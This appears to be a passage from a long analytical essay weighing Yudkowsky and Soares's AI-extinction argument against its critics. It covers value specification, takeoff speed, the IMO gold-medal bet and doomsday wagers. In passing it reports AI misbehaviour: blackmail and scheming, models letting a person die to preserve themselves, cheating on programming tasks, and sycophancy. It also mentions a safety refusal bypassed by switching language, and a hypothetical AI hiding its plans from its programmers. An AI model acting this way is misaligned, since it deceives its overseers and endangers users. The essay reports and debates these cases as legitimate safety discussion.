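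The defender answered that safeguards have often failed to carry over to new situations. Companies trained chatbots to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes in English, but in 2024 users could still get around the refusals by asking in Portuguese. An AI that develops new ways of thinking might evade its monitors in the same way. In the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares similarly compare AIs to captive dragons that will roast their owners once grown, however slowly they grow. Barnett and colleagues objected that nobody knows how dragons mature, and that there is a long stretch between powerless and all-powerful. Microsoft, for instance, would be hard to shut down but can't conquer the world.

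However fast AI improves, there must be a first moment when an AI could defeat humanity if it tried, and people will have practiced only on weaker AIs before then. A gradual takeoff still gives them more practice, on systems closer to the dangerous one, so it should improve their chances at least somewhat.

Suppose someone puts the chance of doom at 99 per cent after a fast takeoff and 80 per cent after a gradual one. If they are 90 per cent sure of a fast takeoff, their overall chance of doom is about 97 per cent. If they become only 30 per cent sure, it should fall to about 86 per cent. It can stay near 99.5 per cent only if a gradual takeoff is almost exactly as deadly as a fast one. Yudkowsky and Soares may believe that, but they would need to argue for it. The charge fits this case better than anything else the critics bring up, because a fast takeoff used to be an important premise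 and has become optional without any visible loss of confidence.

### Barnett's argument about human values

The most detailed dispute over whether MIRI should have updated began with a LessWrong post two years before the book. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that GPT-4's grasp of right and wrong was good news that MIRI had failed to take into account. Many people read him as saying that MIRI had expected AI not to understand human values. He said at the top of the post, and repeatedly afterwards, that he was not claiming this.

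Barnett distinguished three achievements. First, an AI might understand human values but keep quiet or lie about them. Second, people might have a "human value function" they can consult, which rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. Third, an AI might pursue the outcomes that function rates highly. Barnett agreed that MIRI had never doubted the first and had always worried about the third. He claimed that MIRI had also expected the second to be hard, and that GPT-4 came close to providing it, because anyone could describe an outcome to GPT-4 and usually get a sensible verdict.

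He had old texts to support this. In "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" (2007), Yudkowsky imagined wishing for your mother to be further from a burning building and having a genie throw her out of it. The wish leaves out that you want her alive and unhurt, and he argued that a safe wish would have to contain all the judgements you would make. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this fairly realistic for fictional AI. He said the first difficulty was that Mickey's instructions "left out a bunch of other terms Mickey cares about", but GPT-4 would not flood the room if given the same instructions.

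Bensinger answered with other passages, some from the same works. The abstract of Soares's 2016 paper says that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". MIRI's 2017 technical agenda says it is not enough to build systems "smart enough to figure out the intended goals". It gives the example that people use contraceptives even though they know evolution "intended" sex for reproduction.

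Yudkowsky had told a similar story in a 2016 talk. Programmers build an AI to produce smiles, and at first it makes people happy. As it gets smarter, it asks whether it can inject people with heroin, and the programmers add a penalty for drugs. Later it realises that they would also object to its next idea, altering people's brains, so it hides the idea and keeps behaving well. The programmers are delighted because it "seems to be getting lots of new moral problems right". This AI holds conversations in English and understands what people want, but it doesn't want the same things. Yudkowsky made this distinction years before anyone could talk to GPT-4, so MIRI did not make it up to explain away language models.

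In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the 2007 essay saying that it was about the complexity of the goals people would have to give a superintelligence, and had nothing to do with what a superintelligence could predict or understand. Barnett replied that the note didn't answer him, because his point was about how hard it is to specify values, and he had set aside the problem of getting an AI to want them. At least one other reader also thought Yudkowsky had missed this distinction.

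Bensinger did address it, asking what anyone gains by consulting an AI about values when they could always consult a person. Barnett thought having the function inside a computer was very valuable, because people could in principle connect it to a system that acts on its output.

A harder question is how good the function needs to be. Bensinger thought that goals which look fine when an AI pursues them weakly tend to lead to bad results when it pursues them very hard. Suppose one plan in a million is a disaster that GPT-4 gives top marks. Someone who asks it about a hundred plans will almost certainly never see one, but an AI that searches a billion plans for the best score will find about a thousand, and may well pick one. Barnett considered it unreasonable to demand better than human judgement, and didn't think the old essays had demanded it. He also quoted Yudkowsky's later statement that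 he was not asking for perfection, only for an AI that would almost certainly not "disassemble literally everyone".

Barnett is right on the narrow point that MIRI's writers presented specifying values as a real difficulty, and that for everyday cases it has turned out easier than *Fantasia* would suggest. Soares granted part of this when he agreed that one possible reason for worry, an AI that has had hardly any contact with humanity, does not apply to language models. How much this should lower anyone's estimate of doom depends on how big a part of the problem specification was. Bensinger remembered MIRI treating it as "smallish but nontrivial" in 2014, and admitted that its terminology had been needlessly confusing. Yet in a 2017 talk Soares said that the critical work was "mostly" in designing a good way for AI to learn values and in connecting the result properly to its actions. A plain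 reading of that talk supports a larger update than the small one Bensinger's account implies.

### Whether good behaviour counts

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett also made a bolder claim, which the distinction between understanding and wanting doesn't rebut. He granted that GPT-4 might be faking its good behavior, but thought the simpler explanation was that training had worked and the model really had acquired the values it displayed. He considered this significant evidence, though not proof, that smarter AIs would be easy to align.

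Yudkowsky and Soares disagree. Their supplement calls language models "noisy sources of evidence" because companies repeatedly train them to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues replied that one could say the same of a coworker who brings in homemade cookies, since a poisoner might do that too. But this comparison leaves out the training. The cookies would be much weaker evidence about the coworker if the office had fired everyone who didn't bring them.

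The trouble is that the same supplement treats bad behaviour as informative. It lists six kinds of case:

- Claude Opus 4 blackmailing and scheming.
- Several models choosing to let a person die to preserve themselves, in a scenario that Anthropic invented.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on programming tasks.
- Grok calling itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT becoming extremely sycophantic after an update.
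- Chatbots driving users to delusion or suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that these six cases look just like what their theory of "alien drives" predicts, in contrast to the view that AIs are easy to make nice. Barnett and colleagues reply that all six are rare and recognisably human failings.

Anyone who counts bad behaviour as evidence for a theory must count its absence as evidence against the theory. The table uses invented numbers for a reader who starts out undecided between the two views.

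| What happens this year | Chance if AIs have alien drives | Chance if they are easy to make nice | Reader's belief in alien drives afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious scandal | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| No scandal | 10% | 40% | 20% |

The scandal was likely on both views, so it raises the reader's belief by only 10 points, whereas a quiet year would have lowered it by 30. The two effects must go in opposite directions, but they can differ in size. The scandals did happen, so Yudkowsky and Soares can claim modest support from them, provided they would have accepted that events going smoothly counted against their theory.

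Harms suggests that the loss would have been small. Harms thinks current models do misbehave, but adds that even if everything seemed fine, "I would not believe LLMs are aligned". One reason is that training on human approval teaches an AI to please whoever is judging it, so an AI trained this way by slaveholders would have learned to argue for slavery. Another is that today's models may look friendly only because they are too weak to do much damage. These are reasonable grounds for learning little from good behaviour, but they also mean that years of well-behaved AI would hardly change MIRI's view, which is much of what the critics complain about.

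One commenter in the exchange with Collier described the authors' position as "it's obvious, unless we were to learn new surprising information", and added that many people wrongly count observations of language models as such information. When Bensinger asked Soares what sort of alignment result would impress him, Soares said a specific and comprehensive understanding of models, shown for example by precisely predicting the next generation's capabilities and quirks before anyone runs it. Researchers could attempt that before superintelligence exists, so his answer addresses the charge that nothing could count against the theory.

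But success would show that people had come to understand AI much better, and the book's forecast applies only to a superintelligence built with roughly today's understanding. Soares could then become more hopeful without giving up the claim in the title.

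## The Olympiad gold-medal bet with Paul Christiano

Yudkowsky did give a probability on one question about AI that could be checked against events within a few years. In November 2021 he put the chance that an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 at 16 per cent or more. Paul Christiano gave it about half that. AI won gold in July 2025, so Yudkowsky's defenders can now cite a success for which he and a rival had both put forecasts in writing.

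### How they ended up betting on mathematics

Christiano offered to bet Yudkowsky on any question about AI, science or technology, rather than keep arguing about past surprises like AlphaGo. He listed theorem proving and mathematical reasoning among the areas where he expected to do better, and he thought he understood modern AI better than Yudkowsky did.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a question to bet on. Yudkowsky believed they would both forecast the next few years by extending current trends, and would disagree mostly about how things end. He named developments that sounded to him more like Christiano's future than his own, such as ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, but Christiano didn't expect that either. They also looked for something Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could make a surprising prediction too. They found no clear disagreement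 that would resolve, as Christiano put it, "before the end of days".

They settled on the IMO Grand Challenge, which invites researchers to build an AI that wins an Olympiad gold medal. Yudkowsky put the probability of success at 16 per cent or more and said he would have to look into it before going higher. He seems to have seen a forecast on Metaculus, found it absurdly low and doubled it. Then he noticed that the challenge required the developers to publish their program before the contest began. He thought this condition could cause a correct prediction to be counted as wrong for no good reason, so he said he would stand by more than 16 per cent for "the technical capability existing by end of 2025".

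Christiano had competed at the Olympiad in 2008. His first reaction was that an AI gold medal by 2025 was out of the question, and early in the conversation he put the probability below 4 per cent. He raised this to 8 per cent after looking up old problems and medal thresholds. In some years, solving four of the six problems is enough for gold, and most geometry problems and many equations and inequalities suit machines. A program with four contests to try might therefore win gold once by luck without being able to solve really hard problems. Christiano later called his first reaction a classic case of overestimating the difficulty of tasks in one's own field.

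### The terms

In February 2022, after OpenAI had published some results on formal mathematics, Christiano wrote the predictions down in a LessWrong post, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. They came to this:

- The event was that an AI built before the contest could win gold at the 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025 Olympiad, within the time limits of the Grand Challenge.
- Christiano gave it less than 8 per cent and Yudkowsky more than 16.
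- Christiano also gave less than 4 per cent to an AI solving the single hardest problem at one of those contests. Yudkowsky never named a figure for that.

The bet was for epistemic credit, not money. Yudkowsky would get one bit of it if an AI won gold. Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want to claim more than that after a win, and invited him to state a higher probability beforehand. After emailing Yudkowsky, Christiano treated the prediction as exactly 16 per cent.

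He also set a rule for deciding which problem was the hardest. It would be problem 6, unless problem 6 was geometry, or problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things). In either of those cases, it would be problem 3.

Unusually, Christiano also said in advance how a gold medal would change his mind. He might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent, and his probability of a hard takeoff (a fast, sudden one) from 30 to 50 per cent. He would take gold as evidence that social facts and engineering effort limit the speed of AI progress more than the slow, smooth growth of machine learning does. If an AI won gold in only some of the four years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, he would raise both probabilities somewhat less. He would not change them if it won silver or bronze.

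Christiano didn't think the bet tested his main disagreements with Yudkowsky. He expected smooth progress only in crowded fields, and few people had worked on theorem proving. He described the bet as mostly a "brute test" of an intuition about a field he had never worked in.

### What one bit is worth

If an AI won gold, the likelihood ratio would be 0.16/0.08 = 2, or one bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favour. If none did, the ratio would be 0.92/0.84 ≈ 1.10 in Christiano's favour, or about an eighth of a bit. The second result would be much weaker evidence because both men expected no gold. The table shows how much these ratios depended on the exact probabilities.

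| Christiano's probability | Yudkowsky's probability | Yudkowsky's credit for a gold | Christiano's credit for no gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 16% | 1 bit | 0.13 bits |
| 4% (his early figure) | 16% | 2 bits | 0.19 bits |
| 8% | 30% (if Yudkowsky had gone higher) | 1.9 bits | 0.39 bits |

The person who set up a betting market on the question converted this into play money. If each man starts with 1,000 units, Yudkowsky has to win 333 units from Christiano to end up with twice as much as him. At odds of nine to one, Yudkowsky would risk only 37 units.

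One bit of evidence is not enough to overcome strong distrust. If a reader trusts Christiano ten times as much as Yudkowsky, each win for Yudkowsky halves that ratio. One win leaves Christiano ahead by 5 to 1, and Yudkowsky would need four to move ahead, at 1.6 to 1.

Yudkowsky would normally lose most bets at 16 per cent, and winning four in a row would be very unlikely. If 16 per cent were exactly right every time, his average gain would be 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits per bet. He would need about 67 bets like this one to make up a ten-to-one deficit. Christiano likewise wrote that such updates are slow and that a bigger portfolio of bets would be better.

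Christiano soon decided that even one bit was too much to use as advice. His post originally told readers who had given the two men equal weight to give Yudkowsky twice as much after a gold, and Christiano 1.1 times as much after no gold. A commenter thought this far too strong and suggested 1.05 and 1.005 instead. (At 1.05 per win, Yudkowsky would need 48 straight wins to overcome ten-to-one distrust.)

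Christiano agreed that his advice was unreasonable and moved it to a footnote. He pointed out that readers have other evidence about the two men, and that this evidence is not independent of the bet. He also said the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, while readers want to know whose model of AI is right. He still endorsed the method in general, but thought it would be reasonable here "to just not update much one way or the other".

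### Gold in July 2025

DeepMind came close to gold in 2024, when its systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. But people first had to translate the problems into formal mathematical language, and the systems took up to three days to solve some of them, according to DeepMind's account, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Human contestants get four and a half hours for each set of three problems.

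On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of that year's six problems. On 21 July, Google DeepMind announced that an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think had done the same. Both models scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. They worked from the official wording of the problems, wrote their proofs in ordinary language and kept to the contestants' time limits. Three former Olympiad medallists graded OpenAI's proofs, and the Olympiad's coordinators graded DeepMind's.

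The result surprised many people in the field. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's effort, recalled in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* that in 2021 his doctoral supervisor made him forecast AI's progress in mathematics. Wei predicted that by July 2025 AI would score 30 per cent on MATH, a much easier set of competition problems, and he thought everyone else was too optimistic.

Neither system solved problem 6. The difficulty ratings below come from Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, and appear in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

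| Problem | Field | Difficulty | Did the two systems solve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Yes |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Yes |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Yes |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Yes |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Yes |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | No |

Problem 6 was combinatorics, so neither exception in Christiano's rule applied and it counted as the hardest problem of 2025. He was right that AI would probably fail on it. Nobody can compute a likelihood ratio because Yudkowsky gave no number, but it would probably have been close to 1. If Yudkowsky had given AI an 8 per cent chance of solving the problem, against Christiano's 4, the ratio would have been 0.96/0.92, or about 0.06 bits in Christiano's favour.

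### Who won

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* that the bet's outcome was not "super clear cut", because much of Christiano's doubt had been about the hardest problem. But that was a separate prediction from the one on which both men gave numbers, which was about gold and which Yudkowsky won.

The deadline had been more open to dispute. Yudkowsky had spoken of a capability existing by the end of 2025, whereas Christiano had written of an AI built before the contest. Before the 2025 contest, Christiano wrote on the market page, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that he would concede if a credible public announcement showed that an AI built before 15 July had fully solved enough problems for gold. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible, but the company couldn't adjust its system after seeing the problems,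 or make a hundred attempts and report the best one.

Christiano added that he would have said 10 per cent if the question had been whether an AI could solve the 2025 problems by the end of the year. That would have reduced Yudkowsky's credit for a win to about 0.7 bits. Both systems won gold within days of the contest, so the later deadline would not have changed the outcome.

The market was on Manifold, where people mostly bet play money. Its creator had promised to resolve it as "yes" if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. It resolved "yes", and a commenter under Christiano's post noted that this happened "with Paul confirming". (Some copies of the market page list it as resolved "N/A" on 9 December, but they show a sweepstakes version that Manifold had cancelled months before the contest because the terms were too loose.) In spring 2025, Yudkowsky expected that he and Christiano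 would work out how their debate had settled and, he hoped, write it up. No joint account seems to have appeared.

### How good the forecast was

Christiano was a strong opponent who had competed at the Olympiad, worked in AI, and named mathematics among the areas where he expected to beat Yudkowsky. Other forecasters did worse than either of them. Superforecasters gave the same outcome a 2.3 per cent chance, and in July 2021 the median forecast on one public question was that AI would win gold in 2043. By July 2022 that median had moved to 2029, so Yudkowsky made his forecast before much of the forecasting crowd switched to earlier dates.

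But some people were more optimistic than Yudkowsky. A commenter under Christiano's post in 2022 gave 30 per cent, on little more than a hunch. By the same arithmetic, that commenter beats Yudkowsky by a factor of 0.30/0.16, or 0.9 bits, almost as much as Yudkowsky beats Christiano. Another commenter bet the new Manifold market down from 58 to 40 per cent. Few people had traded on it yet and its price was erratic, but even 40 per cent would have beaten Yudkowsky by 1.3 bits.

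A third commenter thought that most people working in deep learning would have given a probability above 16 per cent. Christiano said this made him uneasy about the bet, because he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the more unusual opinion. Although the win is therefore good evidence that Yudkowsky was right to expect more than Christiano did, it does little to show that he saw something other well-informed people had missed.

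Neither man had put much work into the numbers. Christiano revised his after reading old problems, and Yudkowsky said he hadn't yet looked into the question properly. Christiano also pointed out that Yudkowsky had picked the subject on which they disagreed most. Anyone who can look for a rival's worst opinion has a good chance of finding a real mistake, even if the rival is the better forecaster overall. That is a fair reason to give the win less weight, though Christiano had invited Yudkowsky to choose any topic.

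Yudkowsky also put most of his probability on the wrong outcome. He gave 84 per cent or less to AI not winning gold, while Christiano gave 92 per cent or more, so Yudkowsky won by being less sure that AI would fail. This fits what he had said in their conversations, that the future is hard to predict and that he rarely reaches 75 per cent confidence on anything that isn't obvious. Christiano accepted in advance that a gold would count in favour of this view and suggest that his own forecasts were too narrow.

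This success is quite different from being right at 95 or 99 per cent. Avoiding overconfidence about an AI milestone deserves some credit, but the forecast was cautious, unlike the dramatic ones that critics object to.

### Whether easy problems decided it

Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* called medals "a fickle metric". The score needed for gold depends on how well the human contestants do, and humans and AI find different problems hard. An AI may therefore win gold because the problems happened to suit it.

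Epoch AI concluded afterwards that this had roughly happened. An Olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems, but in 2025 only one was hard. Since 2000, only one other year had at least five problems rated 25 or lower in difficulty. AI could already solve problems like these. In May 2025 Google had announced that Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the American olympiad, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. Problem 6, rated 50, was far harder than anything AI had solved before. The contest therefore showed only that AI's ability was somewhere between "medium" and "brutal".

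The details of the proofs support this. Problem 3 becomes easy once a contestant tries the obvious step of putting prime numbers into the given condition. In problem 1, a human can see from a picture that removing a line leaves a smaller version of the same triangle, while the AI systems reached that conclusion through paragraphs of algebra. Epoch AI was more impressed by their reliability, because each system had a single submission and produced five proofs without a logical gap.

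This is a good argument about how much AI improved in the summer of 2025, but it is a weaker argument against Yudkowsky's forecast. He and Christiano made their predictions in 2021 and 2022, when AI was nowhere near this level. If AI could already solve medium Olympiad problems by the spring of 2025, it had progressed much faster than Christiano expected. Christiano said before the contest that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of his expectations.

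Much of Christiano's 8 per cent came from the chance that one contest would happen to suit machines. He imagined that a more traditional theorem prover might win gold in a year when 28 points or fewer were enough. Instead, two language models won gold in a year that required 35 points. But he was right to doubt that a language model could solve a hard combinatorics problem.

Luck still affects how much credit Yudkowsky should get. Shortly before the result, the Manifold market stood at 45 per cent. If that was about right, Yudkowsky's expected gain was 0.45 × 1 − 0.55 × 0.13, or about 0.4 bits. If the exam had included two hard problems, the first gold might have come in 2026. Christiano would then have gained 0.13 bits, even though AI had improved at almost exactly the same speed.

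Later events make it hard to treat the gold medal as a fluke. In July 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt wrote that an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then an open problem about prime numbers, was obviously not "clearly on the horizon". In November 2026 mathematicians had a proof made with AI.

### What the gold says about takeoff

Christiano's plan to raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent would have been a large change, more than doubling the odds from 7 to 3 against to even. But he had said he would move less if AI won gold in only one of the four years and did not solve the hardest problem, which is what happened. By his own standard, the medal should have moved him to somewhere between 30 and 50 per cent.

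The way AI reached gold gives some support to both men. OpenAI's Noam Brown said that Wei had pursued a research idea few people believed in, and that the result surprised even many researchers at the company. That sounds like the kind of jump Yudkowsky expects. But DeepMind got the same score with a somewhat different approach, and Epoch AI notes that a much smaller company, Harmonic, solved the same five problems with formal proofs. Three groups reaching the same level at the same contest looks more like many developers advancing together, as Christiano expects, than one AI leaving everyone else behind.

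Readers who use the medal to update their views on takeoff also risk counting it twice. Someone might raise their probability of a hard takeoff because AI won gold, give Yudkowsky more weight because he predicted it better, and then raise the probability again because Yudkowsky expects a hard takeoff. The second increase would come largely from the same evidence as the first.

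## Other bets, and why extinction is hard to bet on

Yudkowsky's other public bets have gone worse than the Olympiad one. LessWrong's *Bets registry*, where members record their wagers, lists two settled bets of his, both of which he lost. He lost two larger ones in 2016. He also has three open bets on whether the world will survive, or at least stay much as it is. These bets bear more directly on the extinction forecast but are much harder to interpret.

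### Physics, arithmetic and politics

In November 2009 Yudkowsky predicted that physicists would not find the Higgs boson, a particle predicted by physicists' theory of how other particles get their mass. A later LessWrong thread, *Eliezer apparently wrong about higgs boson*, quotes him explaining that he didn't think modern physics "has its act sufficiently together" to predict such a thing. He invited bets, and Rolf Andreassen, a particle physicist, staked $25 at even odds that strong evidence for the particle would appear in the 2014 edition of a standard physics reference. CERN announced the discovery in July 2012, and Andreassen won.

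Yudkowsky accepted even odds, which implied that he gave the Higgs at most a 50 per cent chance. Someone who had given it 80 per cent would have scored at least 0.7 bits better. He was also judging whether a whole field of experts knew what it was doing, and he got that wrong. His AI forecast requires a similar judgement, because most AI researchers don't share his near-certainty of extinction. One reader of the thread thought the Higgs prediction hardly counted against him, since physics is not his speciality, but Christiano later cited it against him.

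Yudkowsky did better in 2011, when he sided with the experts. Physicists had reported particles that seemed to move faster than light, and a mathematician had announced a proof that ordinary arithmetic contradicts itself. Yudkowsky bet against both claims, and both soon proved wrong. An admirer on LessWrong listed these bets as successes, but another reader pointed out that experts had expected the same results. On a logarithmic score, someone who is correctly 99 per cent sure of such a result earns only about 0.01 bits more than someone who is 98 per cent sure.

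Yudkowsky's remaining losses are weak evidence about his own judgement. He bet $5 against Gwern's $100 that his fan-fiction novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, would win a Hugo award by 2017. At those odds, the bet was worth taking if he thought a win was at least about 5 per cent likely. In 2016 he lost several thousand dollars betting against AlphaGo and several thousand more betting that Donald Trump would not become president. He said he was following superforecasters both times.

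Soares has made almost no forecasts that can be scored. The registry lists no bets by him, and it is hard to find public forecasts in which he gives both a date and a probability. Yudkowsky made the wrong forecasts about nanotechnology, home-built AI and the Higgs boson, so they are at most indirect evidence about Soares.

### Paying the pessimist first

Someone who bets on the end of the world can't collect afterwards. The economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky got around this in January 2017 by having the optimist pay first. Caplan (2017) set out the terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*:

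- Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once.
- Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI with the wrong goals has not ended the world by 1 January 2030.
- Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth".
- Caplan also wins if someone deliberately ends the world with an AI under their control.
- If everyone still seems to be here, the world counts as surviving, even if an AI might be deceiving them.

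Let p be the probability that the world ends in the way the bet describes. Yudkowsky receives $100 for certain, and his expected repayment is $200 × (1 − p). The two amounts are equal when p is 50 per cent, so by taking the bet, Yudkowsky seems to be saying that AI will probably kill everyone by 2030.

It is a much weaker statement once interest is counted, because a payment due in 13 years is less of a burden than the same payment today. If Yudkowsky discounts the payment at a yearly rate r above inflation, he breaks even when p = 1 − (1 + r)^13 / 2. The table compares this break-even probability with what he would owe in 2030 if he had borrowed the $100.

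| Yearly rate above inflation | Break-even probability of doom | Repayment on a $100 loan |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | $100 |
| 2% | 35% | $129 |
| 4% | 17% | $167 |
| 5.5% | about 0% | $201 |

The last column shows a problem with the whole design. The economist Scott Sumner asked under Caplan's post how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. If Yudkowsky can borrow at 2 per cent above inflation, he would owe $129 on a loan if the world survives, compared with $200 on the bet. He would owe nothing on either if the world ends, so the loan is better for him however sure he is of doom. Caplan called the bet mainly a wager that real interest rates would stay below 5.5 per cent.

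The bet is equally weak evidence of what Caplan believes, who finds the worry fanciful. If his money would otherwise earn 2 per cent above inflation, he needs only a 65 per cent chance of repayment to break even. Someone who thought doom by 2030 was 30 per cent likely could therefore have taken his side.

Yudkowsky might also fail to pay. One reader thought the most important question was whether both men, or their heirs, would remember the bet and bother to settle it. If Caplan thought there was a one-in-five chance of default, he should have accepted only if he put the probability of doom below about 19 per cent. The risk of default is hard to remove, because someone who expects the world to end benefits from the money only by spending it beforehand, and may then be unable to repay it in 2030.

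Yudkowsky also had mixed motives. He explained in the comments that Caplan had won every bet he had ever made, while Yudkowsky had just lost two. He had asked, half in jest, to bet on the end of the world so that Caplan's winning streak might save it. He stressed that the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance", though he conceded that readers might infer something from his choice of 2030. It would be unfair to him to count the bet as a forecast with a probability above 50 per cent. If Caplan wins, that won't count against the book's main claim either, because the claim has no date.

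### Larger and stranger doomsday bets

Greg Colbourn, who expects AI to cause extinction soon, has made two similar bets on worse terms. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the first, made in 2024. His opponent gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports, and Colbourn must return €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if he or an heir is alive at the end of 2027. Over a term of just under four years, this is equivalent to borrowing at about 21 per cent a year above inflation.

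A commenter objected that Colbourn could do better with an ordinary loan. Colbourn answered that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income, and that loans against his cryptocurrency cost about 10 per cent and carried their own risks. He also said that money for PauseAI was worth far more in 2024 than it would be later, and he wanted to show publicly that he was serious. He had considered offering his house as security, but had heard that such a contract probably wouldn't be enforceable.

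In 2026 Caplan paid Colbourn $250, and Colbourn agreed to repay $500, again adjusted for inflation, at the start of 2030. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) remarked that he had never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the last years. This is a good objection to anyone who expects the world to end by a particular date. It has less force against someone who is certain that superintelligence would be fatal but thinks it might take another twenty years to arrive, because lenders would want their money back before then.

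In the registry's most relevant bet, which is also one of its smallest, a reader calling himself Unknown paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008. Yudkowsky will owe him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone designs a superintelligent AI "without paying any attention to Friendliness" and the world doesn't end. The bet is close to the conditional claim that Yudkowsky and Soares made in their book 17 years later. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky breaks even if there is a 1 per cent chance that such an AI appears and people survive it. If the AI is certain to appear, he breaks even at a 99 per cent chance that it ends the world. If it has an even chance of appearing, he breaks even at a 98 per cent chance that it ends the world once it appears.

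Unlike the other doomsday bets, this one doesn't depend on a date, and if Yudkowsky is wrong about superintelligence, there will be someone around to collect. But $10 is too little to show conviction, and the wording has aged badly. The leading AI companies all do some work on alignment, so if one of them built a superintelligence and everyone lived, Yudkowsky could reasonably say that the condition hadn't been met. (In the third open bet, which runs until 2112, $100 paid in 2012 stands against $200 if the Earth and ordinary human life are still much the same.)

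### Looking for a bet before the end

A bet on an earlier event avoids most of these difficulties if the two sides expect different outcomes. Christiano and Yudkowsky spent much of autumn 2021 looking for such an event, and the Olympiad was the only one they settled on.

In September 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed possible bets with Ajeya Cotra, who studied AI timelines. Cotra suggested choosing a set of AI benchmarks and counting how many broke above their trend within two or three years. Yudkowsky expected this to fail because Christiano would forecast that any trend Yudkowsky pointed to would continue, even if Yudkowsky thought only his own theory predicted it.

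Christiano and Yudkowsky came closer to a bet on the Riemann hypothesis. Christiano gave a one in three chance of an automated proof before the world economy was growing by a sustained 7 per cent a year. Yudkowsky put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at about 65 per cent if AI took a relatively long time to arrive, and 40 per cent if it took about five years. He then wondered whether they were rushing into a formal bet, and they moved on.

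AI has since helped prove the hypothesis, and world growth is far below 7 per cent. If the proof counts as automated, Yudkowsky's figures give a likelihood ratio in his favour of between 0.40/0.33 and 0.65/0.33, or roughly a quarter of a bit to one bit of evidence. At the top of that range he would gain as much as he did from the Olympiad. Yudkowsky meant the 0.40 for a world that ended within about five years, and those years have passed, so 0.65 probably fits better. But the two men weren't answering quite the same question. Christiano also said the next day that such a proof would not surprise him much, because he didn't know how hard formal mathematics was compared with other useful work for AI.

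Christiano gained some credit of his own that November. Yudkowsky brought up EfficientZero, a system that had learned to play Atari games from very little experience. He said that, if the result was real, it was "straight-up falsifying Paul's view". Yudkowsky first thought the system might need ten to a hundred times less experience than earlier ones, but Gwern estimated about four times less. Christiano thought this roughly matched the progress of earlier years. According to their exchange, DeepMind published similar results almost immediately afterwards. Yudkowsky agreed that a fourfold gain didn't challenge Christiano's view and wrote, "you win a Bayes point".

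He added that even if he was right about sudden progress, he would expect to lose such points in most weeks and win more of them back every year or two. This is reasonable, since jumps are rare on his view too. But telling the two views apart would then require a long list of forecasts, and the two sides never made one.

Christiano also suggested a bet on economic growth, in the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Yudkowsky had said that if the world economy doubled within four years before the end of the world, that would look more like Christiano's future than his. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. Christiano proposed a lower threshold, a 25 per cent chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10 per cent before 2045, which would make the economy more than 46 per cent larger. Both men would have to agree that automation was the cause, so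 a recovery from a pandemic wouldn't count. Yudkowsky would win once the end of the world looked close enough.

Yudkowsky could therefore collect on the bet before humanity went extinct. But he might have to convince Christiano that extinction was near, at a time when a small sum would hardly matter to either of them. They do not seem to have agreed on terms.

People who disagree about growth can bet on it. Caplan bet Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, on growth over the next twenty years. Caplan writes in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that Karnofsky believes his side would have lost in every previous twenty-year period of human history. Karnofsky was willing to predict something unprecedented by a fixed date, which Yudkowsky mostly avoids doing.

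### Why they found so little

Yudkowsky's explanation was that both theories fitted the present world and differed mainly about its last days. He thought that "mostly the future is not all that predictable with a few rare exceptions", so he had few surprising forecasts to offer. He also distrusted benchmarks, because researchers optimise for them and the scores then lose their meaning. He thought the two of them should first work backwards from their different pictures of the end to find where their predictions diverged.

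Christiano was more impatient, and said he wanted to bet largely because Yudkowsky kept claiming that reality surprised "people like Paul". He argued that if his way of reasoning was so bad, Yudkowsky should be able to name a future case where it would fail. Christiano offered bets on language models, translation, computer vision and robotics, and expected to outperform Yudkowsky in almost any category they could define.

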